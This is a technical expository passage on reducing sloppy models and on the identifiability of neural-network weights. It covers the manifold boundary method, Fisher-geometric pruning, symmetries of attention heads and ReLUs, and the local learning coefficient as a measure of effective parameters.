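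A textbook enzyme reaction shows the same ambiguity. Transtrum and Qiu (2015), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, applied the method to an enzyme that binds a molecule, then either releases it or converts it into a product. The model had three parameters, the rates of binding, release and conversion, and was used to predict the amount of product at three times. Initially the sloppiest direction raised the binding rate and lowered the release rate, but by the time the geodesic reached the edge, both rates were going to infinity with a fixed ratio. The initial eigenvector would therefore have been a misleading guide to this limit, which is the approximation that Michaelis and Menten introduced in 1913, in which binding and release balance almost instantly. From another starting point the geodesic led to a release rate of zero, an approximation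 that Van Slyke and Cullen published in 1914.

### Reducing the growth-factor model

Transtrum and Qiu used this procedure to reduce the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 12 and from 15 independent differential equations to 6. Some of the limits turned a reaction off or made it reach equilibrium instantly. In others, as in the adaptation example, a reaction's rate went to zero while the effects of its product grew to compensate. The small eigenvalues disappeared and the remaining ones barely changed, so the procedure had removed the sloppy parameter combinations and kept the ones the data could determine.

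One of the 12 survivors describes how strongly a protein called C3G affects another called Erk, the last protein in the signalling chain. In the full model the influence passes through three intermediate proteins, Rap1, BRaf and Mek. The reduced model has a direct link with the strength

$$\phi = \frac{k_{\mathrm{Rap1ToBRaf}}\;K_{\mathrm{mdBRaf}}\;k_{\mathrm{pBRaf}}\;K_{\mathrm{mdMek}}}{k_{\mathrm{dBRaf}}\;K_{\mathrm{mRap1ToBRaf}}\;k_{\mathrm{dMek}}}$$

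According to the formula, halving any constant in the numerator has the same effect on Erk as doubling any constant in the denominator. A biologist could use this to predict the effect of a drug or a mutation that changes one of these reactions. As Transtrum and Qiu explain for a similar case, the predictions depend on a ratio of two constants and would hardly change if both were much larger, so the limits do not mean that any constant in the cell is infinite.

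Their 2015 paper repeated the reduction with progressively fewer quantities of interest. The two growth factors are EGF, which makes the cells multiply, and NGF.

| Predictions to preserve | Parameters left |
|---|---|
| Every molecular species in the model | 18 |
| The species measured in the original experiments | 12 |
| Erk's response to EGF and NGF | 6 |
| Erk's response to EGF alone | 4 |

The four-parameter model is a negative feedback loop, much like the one between *A* and *B*. Transtrum and Qiu accepted larger errors to reduce it further, to two equations with two parameters. Choosing a suitable unit of time leaves only one parameter, which measures how quickly the cell recovers relative to how quickly it first responds. Its value for the rat cells was about 1.6.

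Even when a model has few parameters, their formulas can be long. One parameter of the two-parameter model combines 16 kinetic constants and five protein concentrations.

### Artificial neurons

Transtrum also applied the idea to an artificial neuron with two inputs:

$$y = \tanh(\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2 + \theta_3)$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At an edge of this model's manifold all three parameters go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed. For example, with θ = (1, 2, −1) and inputs *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.25, the weighted sum is 0.5 and the output is 0.46. Multiplying all three parameters by ten raises the sum to 5 and the output to 0.9999. In the limit the output is 1 wherever the sum is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. If θ₁ is positive, this means

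$$\tilde y = \begin{cases} \;\;\,1 & \text{if } x_1 > -\phi_1x_2 - \phi_2 \\ -1 & \text{if } x_1 < -\phi_1x_2 - \phi_2 \end{cases} \qquad \phi_1 = \frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1}, \quad \phi_2 = \frac{\theta_3}{\theta_1}$$

The reduced model has two parameters instead of three, and they define a straight line across the plane of possible inputs. This model is a perceptron, a classifier from the 1950s that sorts inputs by which side of a line they fall on. The removed parameter controlled how gradual the transition across the line was.

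For a network of several such neurons, Transtrum argues that repeated limits produce a composition of perceptrons, which can divide the inputs along more complicated boundaries than a single line. Such a network would be easier to read than the original, since each unit would give a yes-or-no output based on its inputs. The argument shows that these networks have the edges the method requires. But Transtrum analysed only one neuron and generalised to networks verbally, without reducing a trained network or measuring how much the limits would lower accuracy.

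The effect of replacing a neuron with a perceptron would depend on its trained weights. If its weighted sums are mostly large, the neuron already behaves almost like a switch, and the replacement would change little. But if it works in the middle of its range, it passes on graded information that a perceptron would destroy. The opposite limit may then be better. If the neuron's output is multiplied by a further weight *b*, as in *b*·tanh(*ax*), letting *a* go to zero and *b* to infinity with *ab* fixed gives the straight line *abx*. As in the adaptation model, the two opposite limits each remove one parameter and lead to different descriptions of what the unit does.

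Transtrum notes that his result also holds if neurons use an S-shaped function other than tanh. Many later networks use unbounded functions instead, such as the rectified linear unit, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights of such a unit by ten multiplies its output by ten, so large weights do not turn it into a perceptron.

### Limits of the method

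The method needs a manifold whose edges have edges of their own, so that the modeller can repeat the cycle. Transtrum found this structure in many kinds of model but could not say in general which models have it. The simplest counterexample is a model whose predictions are linear in its parameters, because its manifold is a flat surface that extends forever. Transtrum and Qiu describe another, a polynomial whose squared coefficients must add up to less than 1. Its manifold is an ellipsoid, which can be very thin but has no corners.

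A geodesic can miss a suitable edge if strong curvature deflects it, as a planet's gravity deflects a passing spacecraft. This happened twice during the reduction of the growth-factor model. Transtrum and Qiu recommend starting again from a nearby point or in a slightly different direction.

Computing *A* takes about as much work as running the model once. Computing the Fisher matrix takes much more, because it requires the derivative of every prediction with respect to every parameter, at many points along the path. Transtrum reports successful reductions of differential-equation models with hundreds of parameters. A neural network with a million weights would have a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, and removing the weights one at a time could take close to a million cycles.

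Transtrum expects human labour to often be the tighter constraint, because someone has to recognise each limit and evaluate it in the equations. He also thinks this work provides the method's insight, since it shows the modeller how each simplification arises. Certain limits recur in models of chemical reactions, and he suggests that software could learn to handle them. Neural networks consist of many copies of a few kinds of unit, so their limits might recur too, but he does not attempt to automate handling them in his paper.

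### Removable parts outside the sloppiest direction

Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, automate a similar reduction for formulas produced by symbolic regression. Programs that evolve such formulas by trial and selection often return expressions with superfluous parts. The group's method, Fisher-geometric pruning, removes those parts after the search has finished. The group argues that looking along the sloppiest direction misses some superfluous parts, because a formula can be very sensitive to a constant whose fitted value is almost exactly zero.

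Their method therefore measures how far each constant is from a value that would simplify the formula. For the value zero, the squared distance is

$$d_k^2 = \frac{\hat\theta_k^2}{(F^{-1})_{kk}}$$

which is the square of the fitted constant divided by its standard error. Constants with a squared distance below 16, or four standard errors, are candidates for removal. Similar tests check whether a constant could go to infinity, or whether two constants could be equal or opposite.

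A formula might have two constants whose effects on the predictions do not overlap. One is 5 with a standard error of 0.5, and the other is 0.002 with a standard error of 0.001. The Fisher information about a constant is 1 divided by its squared standard error, which gives 4 for the first and a million for the second. The first constant is sloppier but necessary, since it is ten standard errors from zero, while the stiff second constant is only two standard errors from zero and can probably be removed.

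This example is weaker evidence against Transtrum's method than it may seem, because he recommends logarithmic coordinates, which multiply the information about each constant by the constant's square. The values then become 100 and 4, the squared distances from zero, and the second constant becomes the sloppier one. Logarithms are less convenient, though, for constants that can change sign, as those in evolved formulas often can.

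The program uses the distance only to choose candidate simplifications. For each one, it substitutes the simpler value into the formula, merges any constants that have become redundant and refits. It then tests the new formula on data held back from fitting and accepts it if the error has risen by no more than 10%. It removes exact redundancies first, because the distance formula, like the geodesic equation, needs an inverse of the Fisher matrix.

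Guidetti and colleagues tested the method on ten artificial problems at two noise levels, with 30 runs of each. In seven of the problems, the method could in principle reach the true formula, and it did so in 47% of runs on average. A version that could only set constants to zero succeeded in 15%, which supports including infinite limits and equalities. Another version always worked on the constant that contributed most to the sloppiest direction. It recovered the true formula less often than the full method, by a median of 40 percentage points.

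The group also pruned six collections of evolved formulas. In five of them, the typical formula that the method changed became both shorter and more accurate. In the comparison with the sloppiest-direction version, a method counted as better on a formula if its result was no worse in length or accuracy and better in at least one of them. The full method was better on more formulas in all six collections. Its widest margin was 28 formulas to 0, and its narrowest was 24 to 12.

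Guidetti and colleagues state that the sloppiest-direction version does not faithfully implement the manifold boundary method. It uses the eigenvector at the current fit and does not follow a geodesic. The results are therefore evidence that the local eigenvector is a poor guide to what can be removed. Transtrum and Qiu followed that direction to an edge of the manifold for the same reason.

Automation also restricts the simplifications available. The program tries only limits of single constants and equalities between pairs, so it misses coordinated limits like the one that sends *k*₁ to zero and *k*₂ to infinity. It makes one change at a time and never goes back, so an early choice can rule out a better final formula. Running time grew roughly as the number of constants to the power 3.6, so doubling the number of constants increased it about twelvefold.

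## Why network weights are not identifiable and when that blocks reduction

The manifold boundary method and Fisher-geometric pruning both need to invert the Fisher matrix, which is impossible when a model contains exact redundancies. Ordinary neural networks contain many, which come from parameter symmetries, or changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. An analyst who knows these symmetries can remove them before starting a reduction. Weight settings where the number of null directions suddenly rises are harder to handle, as is redundancy that exists only on the tested inputs.

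### How many dimensions the exact symmetries remove

If we swap two units of a hidden layer, together with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. Three units have 3! = 6 possible orders, and 100 units have about 10¹⁵⁸. If the units apply tanh, we can also reverse the signs of a unit's bias and all its weights, because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). A layer of three tanh units therefore has 2³ · 6 = 48 equivalent settings. These settings are separate points in the space of weights, so they produce no null directions, and a reduction can start from any of them.

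Rectified linear units, or ReLUs, also allow continuous changes. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ, and dividing the outgoing weight by λ cancels the effect:

$$\frac{v}{\lambda}\,\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda(w\cdot x+\beta)\bigr) = v\,\max(0,\ w\cdot x+\beta)$$

Here *w* is the unit's incoming weights, β is its bias and *v* is its outgoing weight. Each hidden unit adds one null direction of this kind. A network with two inputs, three hidden ReLUs and one output has 13 parameters (nine weights and four biases) and three rescalings, so its function has at most 10 identifiable dimensions.

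Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have a larger symmetry inside their attention heads. An attention head lets each token, or piece of text, collect information from other tokens. The head uses a query matrix *W*_Q and a key matrix *W*_K to compute a score for each pair of tokens, which determines how much information passes between them. For tokens with vectors *x* and *y*, the score is

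$$(W_Qx)^{\mathsf T}(W_Ky) = x^{\mathsf T}\,W_Q^{\mathsf T}W_K\,y$$

so only the product of the two matrices matters. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the resulting redundancy. For any invertible matrix *S*, replacing *W*_Q with *SW*_Q and *W*_K with (*S*⁻¹)ᵀ*W*_K changes the coordinates of the queries and keys but leaves the product alone. With token vectors of length 768 and a head of width 64, the two matrices hold 2 · 64 · 768 = 98,304 weights. The matrix *S* has 64² = 4,096 free entries, so the head loses 4,096 dimensions, or about 4%. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, also act only through their product and lose the same number.

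Rotary position encoding, a common way to encode each token's position, shrinks the query-key symmetry. It rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position, and *S* must be compatible with all these rotations. Morrow finds that this leaves one scaling and one rotation for each of the 32 pairs, so the number of lost dimensions falls from 4,096 to 64. The value and output matrices keep their full symmetry because they act after the scores are computed. In some models, several query heads also share one key matrix. In Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, 64 query heads share eight key matrices of width 128. By Morrow's count, sharing alone cuts the lost query-key dimensions in each layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072, and combining it with rotary encoding leaves 1,024.

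Biases do not shrink the symmetry, because *S* can transform them along with the weights. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the same transformation. Key biases add redundancy. A key bias shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which does not change the output of the softmax function that turns scores into proportions. When Morrow trained a small transformer on Shakespeare's text, the gradients for its key biases stayed at zero to within numerical error.

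The table applies these counts to one transformer layer with 12 attention heads, no attention biases and no rotary encoding. The layer also has an ordinary two-layer network with 3,072 hidden ReLUs.

| Part of the layer | Parameters | Dimensions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | 1,179,648 | 49,152 |
| Value and output matrices | 1,179,648 | 49,152 |
| Two-layer ReLU network | 4,722,432 | 3,072 |
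| Total | 7,081,728 | 101,376 |

The loss is about 1.4% of the parameters, and rotary encoding would roughly halve it. These symmetries therefore explain little of the redundancy observed in networks. Morrow contrasts his estimate that about 90% of attention parameters are meaningful with Frankle and Carbin's 2019 pruning experiments, which suggested closer to 10–20%. Most of the savings would have to come from weights that affect the function only slightly, or only on unusual inputs.

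### When the function determines the weights

These counts would understate the exact redundancy if networks had other symmetries, so mathematicians have asked when a network's function determines its weights up to the known symmetries.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, recount that Sussmann found conditions in 1992 under which the weights of a network with S-shaped activation functions are essentially unique. The network has to be minimal, meaning that no smaller network of the same kind computes the same function. In 1994, Fefferman found conditions under which the function of a tanh network determines even its architecture. In these cases, the weights are unique up to permutations and sign flips, so there are no exact null directions.

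ReLU networks are more complicated, because changing a unit's weights has no effect on inputs where the unit stays off. Each unit switches on at a boundary in input space, where the network's function normally bends. The boundary of a first-layer unit is straight, but the boundary of a second-layer unit can bend where it crosses a first-layer boundary, by an amount that depends on the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Kording showed in 2020 how to recover the weights from these crossings, up to permutation and rescaling. They assumed that the boundaries of every pair of units in adjacent layers cross, and that the function bends wherever a unit near those crossings switches.

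In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) used such conditions to conclude that every architecture with no hidden layer narrower than the input has a region of weight space with no hidden symmetries, meaning none beyond permutation and rescaling. Phuong and Lampert had proved a similar result in 2020 for networks whose layers never get wider, though they compared each network only with other typical ones. Grillo and Montúfar's more general theorem covers every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have a width of at least two. It implies that the maximum number of identifiable dimensions is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, so the network with 13 parameters does reach 10.

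The "most" in their title refers to architectures. The theorem guarantees a region of identifiable weights for each of these architectures, but leaves open how large the region is and whether training reaches it. Grillo and Montúfar also found regions in which the network is minimal but still has continuous hidden symmetries, so deleting superfluous units is not always enough to make the weights identifiable.

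Hidden symmetries can arise in several ways. A unit may stay off for every input, so small changes to its weights have no effect. Two units in adjacent layers may never be on together, so the weight between them has no effect. A later unit may erase a distinction that earlier layers made. The activations entering a layer may all lie in a flat subspace, so the next layer's weights can change in directions perpendicular to it without changing the output.

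A small example shows how much these effects can matter. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, study a network with one input, two hidden ReLUs and a ReLU at the output, which has seven parameters. Writing *R* for a ReLU, two of the functions it can compute are

$$y_1 = R\bigl(R(x+1)+R(x-1)+1\bigr), \qquad y_2 = R\bigl(-R(-x-1)+R(x-1)-1\bigr)$$

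The function *y*₁ has a starting height, two bends and two slopes, so five numbers describe it. The two rescalings account for the remaining parameters. But *y*₂ simplifies to *R*(*x* − 2), which has one bend and one slope. Its first hidden unit is on only when *x* is below −1, where the output unit is off. So two effective parameters are enough near these weights, and any small change to the first hidden unit leaves the function the same.

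To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick sampled 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and computed the rank of the derivatives on many inputs. With four layers, the rank reached its theoretical maximum in 25% of networks of width 5 and 66% of networks of width 15. With six layers, the shares fell to 1% and 5%. The true shares could be somewhat higher, because any error from using a finite set of inputs lowers the computed rank. The networks were untrained and very narrow by current standards, so the percentages do not carry over to large trained models. But they do show that a region of identifiable weights can exist without containing most networks.

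The theorems for attention are more recent. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) describes all equivalent weights of a single attention layer with shared keys and values. If the matrices have full rank and the heads all differ, the only continuous freedom is the change of coordinates that Morrow counts. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still listed deep non-linear attention as an open problem. Konda has since solved a simplified version in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026), with one head per layer and no masks or skip connections (paths that carry a layer's input past it unchanged). For all but exceptional weights, the function determines each layer's query-key product, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the product of all the value matrices.

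The proof recovers the layers one at a time. If all the tokens are identical, attention has no effect and the output gives the combined value matrix. Konda then makes the tokens differ by a small amount ε. The first layer shifts their average by an amount proportional to ε² and shrinks their differences to the order of ε³. The second layer therefore shifts the average by an amount of order ε⁶, and the third by an amount of order ε¹⁸. With ε = 0.1, the three shifts are of order 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸. The third layer's query-key product is structurally identifiable, but no realistic measurement of this kind could determine it.

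### Removing exact symmetries

An exact continuous symmetry does not block a reduction if the analyst knows what the symmetry is. The analyst can work with invariants, quantities that the symmetry leaves unchanged, such as the product *ab* in the two-weight network. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) does this for transformers by representing each head through matrix products in which any change of coordinates cancels. The products determine the individual matrices up to that change, so the representation keeps everything the function depends on.

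Another solution is to put the weights in a standard form by choosing one representative from each set of equivalent weights. In a ReLU network, we could rescale every unit so that its incoming weights have length 1. For an attention head, Morrow applies a singular value decomposition to the query-key product and divides each singular value equally between the two matrices. During training, he reset the weights to this balanced form every 200 steps. The resets did not worsen the overall loss, which is what we would expect if they changed only redundant dimensions.

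Neither solution makes the weights easy to interpret. For a head with 98,304 query and key weights, the query-key product is a table of 768² = 589,824 numbers with only 94,208 degrees of freedom. A standard form has fewer numbers, but its singular vectors usually mix many of the original coordinates.

In his online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), Shalizi treats redundancy as a reason not to interpret single units. If an equivalent network spreads a feature over many units, the feature may appear in one unit only because of how training started. That objection is strong for the coordinates of queries and keys, because *S* can mix them freely. It is weaker for ReLUs, because their general symmetries only reorder and rescale the units, and mixing two ReLUs normally changes the function.

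The structure of the attention invariants also limits the logarithm trick, which turns products of parameters into sums. What follows is an inference from the algebra, not a result from any of these papers. Each entry of the query-key product is itself a sum of 64 products:

$$(W_Q^{\mathsf T}W_K)_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{64}(W_Q)_{ci}\,(W_K)_{cj}$$

If *S* only rescales the head's 64 internal coordinates, it multiplies each row of *W*_Q by a constant and divides the matching row of *W*_K by the same constant. On a logarithmic scale, this adds and subtracts a fixed amount, so the null direction does not depend on the current weights. But if *S* mixes two rows, the change in each logarithm does depend on them. A single logarithmic pass of Invariant Image Reparameterisation could therefore remove only 64 of the 4,096 null directions, assuming that no weight is zero or changes sign.

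The failure hardly matters for an attention head, because anyone who knows the architecture can multiply the matrices directly. It would matter if training had produced sums of products elsewhere in a network, because nobody would know in advance which sums to compute.

### Singular points

Invariants and standard forms rely on a symmetry that removes the same number of dimensions everywhere they are applied, but at a singular point the Fisher matrix has lower rank than at typical settings. The two-weight network *f*(*x*) = *b*·*a*·*x* has a singular point at *a* = *b* = 0. Its Fisher matrix, whose entries are *b*², *ab* and *a*², has rank 1 everywhere else but is zero there. Every direction is then null, so an analyst who counted null directions would conclude that the network had no effective parameters. Yet moving to *a* = *b* = 0.1 changes the slope from 0 to 0.01, and reversing the sign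 of *b* makes it −0.01, so the function does change, but only to second order.

The settings that compute the zero function form a cross made of the lines *a* = 0 and *b* = 0. On each line the null direction runs along the line, but at the centre neither direction alone describes the redundancy. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that counts based on second derivatives of the loss can be wrong where sets of solutions cross, or where the loss grows with the fourth power of a change in the weights. Both happen at the centre, where the two lines cross and the squared error against the zero function, which is proportional to *a*²*b*², grows as *a*⁴ along the diagonal.

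In this network, an analyst who already knows the product *ab* can use it in place of the two weights everywhere, including at the singular point. No single quantity can replace both weights everywhere in a slightly more realistic unit, *f*(*x*) = *b*·tanh(*ax*). At typical settings the function depends on both *a* and *b*, but if either is zero, the other has no effect. When *a* is small, the function is close to *abx*, so only the product matters in practice. The combinations an analyst should keep therefore depend on the region of weight space.

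The geodesic equation breaks down at these points as well. For this unit, the acceleration of *a* along a geodesic contains the term

$$-\frac{2\,\dot a\,\dot b}{b}$$

which grows without limit as *b* approaches zero, unless *a* or *b* stops moving. The cause is the same as with longitude near the North Pole, where a short walk can change one's longitude by a large amount. At the pole itself, longitude has no meaning. If a trained unit has *b* exactly equal to zero, the remedy is easy, since we can delete the unit. A unit with a very small *b* is more awkward, because the path can become numerically unstable although the Fisher matrix still has an inverse.

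Attention heads have singular points where their query and key matrices lose rank. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) shows that the changes of coordinates account for all the null directions of the query-key product only if both matrices have full rank. A head of width 64 with token vectors of length 768 has 4,096 null directions at full rank and 5,505 if both matrices drop to rank 63. The additional 1,409 directions are null only to first order, so a method that treated them all as symmetries would discard changes that can affect the scores.

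In a deep network, one layer can also make weights in later layers impossible to identify. Konda's simplified attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. If a layer's query-key product is zero, the layer weights all tokens equally, so every token becomes the same. Averaging identical tokens gives the same result however they are weighted, so the query-key products of later layers have no effect on the output and cannot be determined even with more inputs or greater precision.

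Near such a collapse, the later products are identifiable in principle but have extremely weak effects. Konda analysed a three-layer example with 96 weights, in which 44 dimensions were exactly redundant and 52 were identifiable. As all the query and key matrices shrank by a factor *t*, the sensitivities to the first, second and third layers' products fell as *t*, *t*⁵ and *t*¹⁷ respectively. A numerical cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰, relative to the largest sensitivity, detected only 40 of the 52 identifiable dimensions. Treating the other 12 as negligible might be reasonable for predicting outputs at that setting, but they are not exact symmetries. Skip connections can counteract this collapse, and Konda leaves open how often trained networks come close to it.

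### Redundancy that depends on the inputs

Some weights are redundant only on the inputs that the analyst uses. Suppose that two hidden activations always satisfy *h*₂ = 2*h*₁ on a dataset, and that the next unit multiplies them by *w*₁ and *w*₂. Its input is then

$$w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 = (w_1+2w_2)\,h_1$$

and only *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ matters. The weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) are interchangeable on that dataset. But on a new input with *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0 they give 5 and 1, so a reduction that kept only the sum would fail.

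Bushnaq and colleagues identify this linear dependence between activations as one of three sources of redundancy on a dataset. The second is linear dependence between gradients, which measure how the output responds to each unit in a layer. If two units always affect later layers in the same proportions, we can shift part of one unit's contribution to the other. The third is a group of ReLUs that switch on for exactly the same inputs. On those inputs the units behave like a linear layer, so their weights can mix in ways that a ReLU network does not normally allow.

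A small dataset can create far more redundancy than the architecture does. Grigsby and colleagues (2022) point out that the number of identifiable dimensions on a finite set of inputs cannot exceed the number of inputs multiplied by the number of outputs. A network with a million weights and 10 outputs, tested on 1,000 inputs, therefore has at most 10,000 identifiable dimensions and at least 990,000 null directions. Adding more inputs might eliminate most of those null directions.

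This kind of redundancy does not prevent a reduction, because every reduction is relative to stated quantities of interest. It could even be the main source of simplification for someone who wants to understand a network's behaviour on one narrow task. But the resulting combinations are valid only for the inputs used to calculate them. The analyst has to test the reduced model on new inputs from the same task and has no reason to trust it outside that task. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives an example of the opposite case. It proves that, under suitable conditions on two ReLU networks, equal outputs on a specified set of inputs imply equal weights up to permutation and rescaling.

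### Identifiable quantities without identifiable weights

An explanation of a network does not need every weight to be identifiable. It needs the quantities that it mentions to be identifiable, and these can be functions of many weights. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, give a condition for this. Let Φ(θ) be what the observer sees and *Q*(θ) the quantity that the observer wants. Near a given setting, *Q* is a smooth function of Φ if and only if

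$$\ker D\Phi(\theta) \subseteq \ker DQ(\theta)$$

at every nearby setting, where the kernel of a derivative is its set of null directions. In words, every small change that the observations miss must also leave *Q* unchanged. Descours and Lacour prove the result for very wide networks with one hidden layer, which they describe by the distribution of their weights, but the same condition applies to an ordinary list of weights.

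In the two-weight network, the null direction is (*a*, −*b*). The product *ab* passes the test because its change along that direction is *b*·*a* − *a*·*b* = 0. The sum *a* + *b* changes by *a* − *b*, which is zero only where the weights are equal, so it fails the test and an observer of the function cannot determine it.

The theorem also requires the rank of the observations' derivative to stay constant nearby, which excludes singular points. Near a singular point, checking null directions is not enough. For example, a network that multiplies its input twice by the same weight *a* computes *a*²*x*. Suppose an observer wants to know *a*³. The derivatives of *a*² and *a*³ are 2*a* and 3*a*², which are both zero at *a* = 0 and both non-zero elsewhere, so the condition on null directions holds everywhere. But *a* = 0.1 and *a* = −0.1 give the same function and opposite values of *a*³.

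For attention heads, the condition separates useful descriptions from arbitrary ones. The score that a head gives to a pair of token vectors depends only on the query-key product, so it stays the same under every change of the head's internal coordinates. The 17th entry of a query vector can change with those coordinates. An analyst can compute it from the network's file, as with the score, but its value depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the file happens to contain.

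## Measuring how many effective parameters a trained network has

Unlike exact symmetries, the directions in weight space that hardly affect the outputs depend on the training data and the trained weights, so the architecture alone isn't enough to count them. The several ways of measuring a trained network's effective parameters give enormously different results, partly because they count different things. Some count the dimensions that training explores, some count the directions that matter near one trained network, and some count how many numbers need adjusting to teach a network a new task.

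### The dimensions that training explores

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The configurations combined six architectures, with between 0.3 million and 44 million weights, with three optimisers (the rules that adjust the weights), several other training choices and ten random starting points. The group saved each network about 70 times during training and ended up with 151,407 snapshots.

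Networks with different architectures have no weights in common, so the group compared their predictions. For each of the 50,000 training images, a snapshot gives ten class probabilities, nine of which are free because they add up to 1. Its predictions are therefore a single point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The distance between two snapshots *u* and *v* is

$$d(u,v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

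where *N* is the number of images and *p*ⁿ(*c*) is the probability of class *c* for image *n*. Two snapshots that give the same probabilities everywhere are at distance 0. An untrained network that gives each class a probability of 0.1 is at distance 1.15 from a perfect one.

The group then looked for a map with few coordinates that preserves these distances. Three coordinates captured 76% of what they call the stress, and fifty captured 98%. A score of 76% means the error in the centred table of distances is 24% of the table's overall size. On test images the scores were 63% and 95%, and in a smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they were 84% and 96%. The map is unusual because some coordinates, including the second for CIFAR-10, reduce the distance between two points instead of adding to it. But the contributions of successive coordinates fall off over many orders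 of magnitude, as in the hyperribbons of sloppy models.

The networks also followed similar paths, starting near equal probabilities for all classes and ending near the correct labels. Architecture affected the path more than the optimiser did. A large network followed nearly the same path as a smaller one of similar design, but faster. Networks first trained on random labels soon joined the same path.

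In most sloppy models, the manifold is thin because the equations can't produce many different predictions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that this explanation doesn't apply to large networks, because they can fit even random labels. Their model manifold fills the whole space of possible predictions, but training visits only a small part of it, which Mao and colleagues call the training manifold.

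To explain why that part is so thin, they analysed linear models, where the mathematics is tractable. If *r*ₜ is the list of errors on the training examples after *t* steps of gradient descent, then

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \alpha K)\,r_t$$

where α is the step size and *K* is a table of correlations between the inputs. Along an eigenvector of *K* with eigenvalue κ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ακ. In the images, text and sounds that the group examined, these eigenvalues fall off steeply. Suppose that the largest is 1, that each of the others is *e* ≈ 2.7 times smaller than the one before, and that α is 0.5. After 100 steps the first error has vanished, the fifth has shrunk to 40% of its initial size, and the tenth is still at 99.4%. Training has therefore moved the predictions a long way in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Longer training adds dimensions, because the slow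 directions catch up. Small initial weights reduce the number, because all runs then start from nearly the same predictions.

On this account, the low dimension comes from the task's data rather than the network. The proof covers linear models and some closely related models, and the evidence that the result extends to deep networks is indirect. A map built only from snapshots of linear classifiers also represented the deep networks quite well, though less well than a map built from the deep networks' own snapshots.

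A network may need many parameters to describe even if its predictions lie in a low-dimensional set. For example, a single training run traces a curve, which has one dimension however many weights the network has. One number, the position along the curve, determines all 450,000 predicted probabilities, but only if the curve is already known. In the factorisation φ = φ̃ ∘ ψ, the compressing step ψ may return three coordinates, but the step φ̃, which turns them back into predictions, has to contain everything the networks learned about the images. φ̃ also can't classify a new photograph. The coordinates describe how snapshots differ, for example in how far their training has progressed. An explanation would have to cover what all the trained networks have in common, such as the ability to recognise a ship, which the coordinates leave out.

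### How quickly the set of good weights shrinks

The local learning coefficient describes one trained network instead of a collection. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, built it on Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models whose Fisher matrix can lose rank. Starting from weights *w*\* at a minimum of the loss, they consider all nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set follows the law

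$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number *m* is its multiplicity, and if *m* is 1 the logarithm drops out.

In a regular model, where the outputs determine every parameter and the Fisher matrix always has an inverse, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. A tolerance of ε then confines each of the *d* parameters to a range proportional to √ε. The volume is proportional to (√ε)ᵈ, so the coefficient λ is *d*/2, and doubling it gives the number of parameters. Each direction in which the loss stays exactly constant lowers λ by 1/2, because the range in that direction does not shrink as ε does. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance halves. Unlike the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, λ stays the same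 under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

We can work out the volume directly for the two-weight network *f*(*x*) = *b*·*a*·*x*. If the true function is 6*x* and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is (*ab* − 6)². The loss is below ε when *ab* is within √ε of 6, so the weight settings that meet this condition form a strip around the curve *ab* = 6, with a width proportional to √ε, or ε^(1/2). The coefficient is the exponent, 1/2, and doubling it gives one effective parameter, the product *c* = *ab*.

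If the true function is zero, the condition becomes |*ab*| < √ε, and the good settings form a cross. With both weights between −1 and 1, its area is

$$V(\epsilon) = 4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right)$$

The coefficient is still 1/2, but the multiplicity is now 2. Because of the logarithm, reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ divides the area by 7.1 instead of 10. The logarithm comes from the singular point *a* = *b* = 0, where the two arms cross. Around any other point of the cross, the good settings form an ordinary strip. The coefficient gives one effective parameter even at the crossing, where counting null directions gives none.

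Doubling the coefficient λ does not always give a whole number. In an example from Lau and colleagues, the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ and λ is 1/4 at the origin, so the two weights count as half an effective parameter. The coefficient is therefore better described as an effective dimension than as a literal count of parameters.

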